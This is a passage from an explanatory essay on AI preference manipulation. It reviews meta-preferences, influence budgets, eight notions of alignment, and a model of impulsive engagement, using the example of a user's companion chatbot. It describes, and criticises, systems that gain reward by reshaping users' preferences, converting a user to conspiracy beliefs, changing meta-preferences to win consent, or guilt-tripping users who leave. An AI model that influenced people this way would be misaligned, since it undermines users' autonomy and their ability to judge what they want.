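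*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) would restrict the method of influence much further. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic inquiry, and concludes that only inquiry is a general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. A chatbot built on this model would help Nora think about what she gets from her evenings with friends, without steering her towards an answer. That is a good standard for opinions but too narrow for tastes, because people don't come to like jazz by reasoning about it.

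### Learning what users want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that engineers should build this sort of judgement into the product. They object to penalties on "unnatural" preference shifts because some users welcome the changes a recommender causes. They argue that the system has to learn users' meta-preferences (their preferences about which preferences to have) to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

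Their simplest example is the guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys while wishing they didn't. It gets the same click as a film they are proud to enjoy. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that hid every mushroom recipe would suit his tastes but not his wish to change them. Finally, people care how a change happens. Nora might be content to become more of a homebody through reading, but not through guilt.

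Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask permission before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. The second idea seems more practical because Nora's preferences changed over hundreds of conversations, and no single conversation would have justified a warning.

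They admit that a recommender could get around this by changing the user's meta-preferences first, after which the user would consent to the other changes. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to change. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change both. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. A companion chatbot has a better chance of doing so than a video feed, because it can talk to Nora about what kind of person she is.

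Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a system doesn't have to recommend poetry every evening to someone who vaguely wishes they liked it.

Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" for limits that designers place on a system. Besides reflective endorsement, they want it to avoid setting people's impulses against their deeper values, to avoid adding to factual mistakes that affect what people want, and to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. They also limit how much the system may change someone:

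Σ Δₜ ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Δₜ is the distance at step *t* between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under some baseline. *B* is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline, however slowly someone got there. It would therefore catch a gradual change like Nora's. Even a tutoring program that gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics would eventually exhaust any budget, because the distance from a life without the program counts again at every step. Using a human tutor as the baseline, as they suggest for education, avoids this. The moral judgement therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline, and they acknowledge that such choices are partly value judgements.

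### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues approach the problem by asking which version of a person should score the system. Using their model in which people's scoring changes over time, they compare eight notions of alignment:

| Whose judgement counts | Notion of alignment | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Real-time reward: add up reactions as they occur | The system gains by making people easier to please |
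| The person at each moment | Myopic reward: consider only the next reaction | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| The person at each moment | Constrained real-time reward: add up reactions, but leave preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| The person at the start | Initial reward | Can lock in old preferences |
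| The person at the end | Final reward | The system can change people first and collect their approval later |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Natural shifts reward | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still allow bad influence |
| One version chosen as correct | Privileged reward | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | ParetoUD | A single objecting version can block everything |

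Final reward is the most permissive. In the conspiracy example, a system scored by Bob's final preferences would convert him even if it had only one step, because his original objection would no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability", is the most cautious. Every version of the person must expect to do at least as well with the system as with one that does nothing:

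*EU*_θ(system) ≥ *EU*_θ(nothing), for every θ

Among the systems that pass, designers choose one that they can't improve for any version of the user without making it worse for another. The unconverted Bob would veto even one conspiracy theory. The sociable Nora and the stay-at-home Nora, who would each have a veto too, might both accept help with a tax return, but probably not a companion that changed how she spends her evenings. Kanwal and Tran expect that in real cases, following this rule would often mean doing nothing.

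Carroll and colleagues show why the choice is so hard with the case of Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. He is Nora's opposite, since he would approve of the influence beforehand and regret it afterwards. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't protect him, because he would still want to be a poet. Neither does treating that ambition as the correct preference.

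It isn't obvious that the system should hold back, though. More data about Derek wouldn't settle the disagreement, because readers who think a life goes well when it fulfils a person's ambitions will side with the younger Derek, and those who care more about how a life feels will side with the older one.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or demand too much caution. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail, but not that it will fail in a particular product. Their model also has no direct way to score a change from one set of preferences to another, so it can't represent someone who doesn't mind the result but objects to how it came about, which is what Christman thought mattered. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the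 problem.

### When people want two things at once

Nora's preferences changed over a year, but people can also want incompatible things at the same time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with an impulsive self and a considered self, scrolling through a stream of items. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one automatically, as if by habit. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to leave.

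The considered self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected benefit *S* and number of items *T* are

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the considered self wanted. The second covers the overrun, when the user keeps going on impulse after having had enough. If the benefit would be negative, the considered self foresees this and the user stays away.

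Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8:

| *p*, the chance that impulse takes over | Items viewed | Benefit to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

As content gets harder to put down (a higher *p*), people view more and benefit less, until they suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

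Better content can also produce a session of ten items. If *q* rises to 0.9 and *p* is 0, the user views ten items and gets a benefit of 10. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, but it still goes wrong because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want.

Some appeal to impulse can still benefit users if the more tempting items are also more valuable. Suppose an item's value rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. The benefit is then highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 6 instead of 5. A platform that maximized engagement would raise *p* well past that point, until users consumed about 13.6 items and got no benefit.

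The model explains why people regret time they chose to spend, but it helps less with Nora because it assumes that users' preferences are fixed. If a chatbot changed what her considered self valued, *v* would go up, and the change would count as a benefit in the formula. Asking users what they want to see, as some audits of feeds do, has the same limitation, because the answers describe only their considered preferences on that day.

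Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the considered self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. That is easy to accept for their main example, a guest who can't stop eating potato chips. But Nora's considered view that she ought to see her friends might have come from her mother. Franklin and colleagues note that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

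### The case against second-guessing users

Nora could reasonably find all this insulting. Perhaps she is shy and spent her evenings out shouting over loud music at people she had outgrown. Nobody questioned her earlier preference for friends, although her friends had shaped it too, probably with some guilt. If a preference counted as manufactured whenever someone else helped cause it, hardly anyone would have preferences of their own.

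Paternalism means interfering with a person's actions or knowledge, against their will, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it violates autonomy because it treats the person as unable to judge what is good for them. Overruling someone may sometimes be justified, but it shows them less respect than letting them make their own mistakes, even when outside pressures limit their independence.

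The risk is greater with theories that limit what an autonomous person may choose. Some philosophers hold that people who live under another's control aren't autonomous, however freely they accepted it. Critics reply that this reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. Someone who holds such a theory could declare Nora unfree without asking her anything, because a company controls her companion.

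Respect for autonomy is also an argument for personalized AI. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averaged preferences imposes the dominant group's norms on everyone else. She accepts that personalization can lock in people's values or help a system manipulate them, and proposes safety limits that would apply to every user. Her approach is fairer to people with unusual tastes, but it doesn't settle what to do when the model helped create those tastes.

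The paternalism objection is strong against taking Nora's chatbot away or telling her that she doesn't really enjoy it, but much weaker against limits on the company. A rule against guilt-tripping people who say goodbye doesn't override any choice of hers, and telling her how the company selects versions of the chatbot gives her more information. Banning warm chatbots would be harder to defend, since the warmth may be what she values.

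Outsiders can protect a user's ability to change her mind without judging her present tastes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system induced from flourishing through a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. It warns that an AI agent could pursue a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise it. A choice that is hard to reverse, such as having a child, can be just as much a person's own as any other, but a company has no good reason to make leaving a chatbot difficult.

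Nora could test her preference by spending a month without the chatbot and then deciding whether to go back. Her answer would be better evidence than her approval today because the chatbot would have less influence on her. But if her friends have drifted away in the meantime, the month will be lonely, and she may return to the chatbot because their company is out of reach, as the grapes were for the fox.
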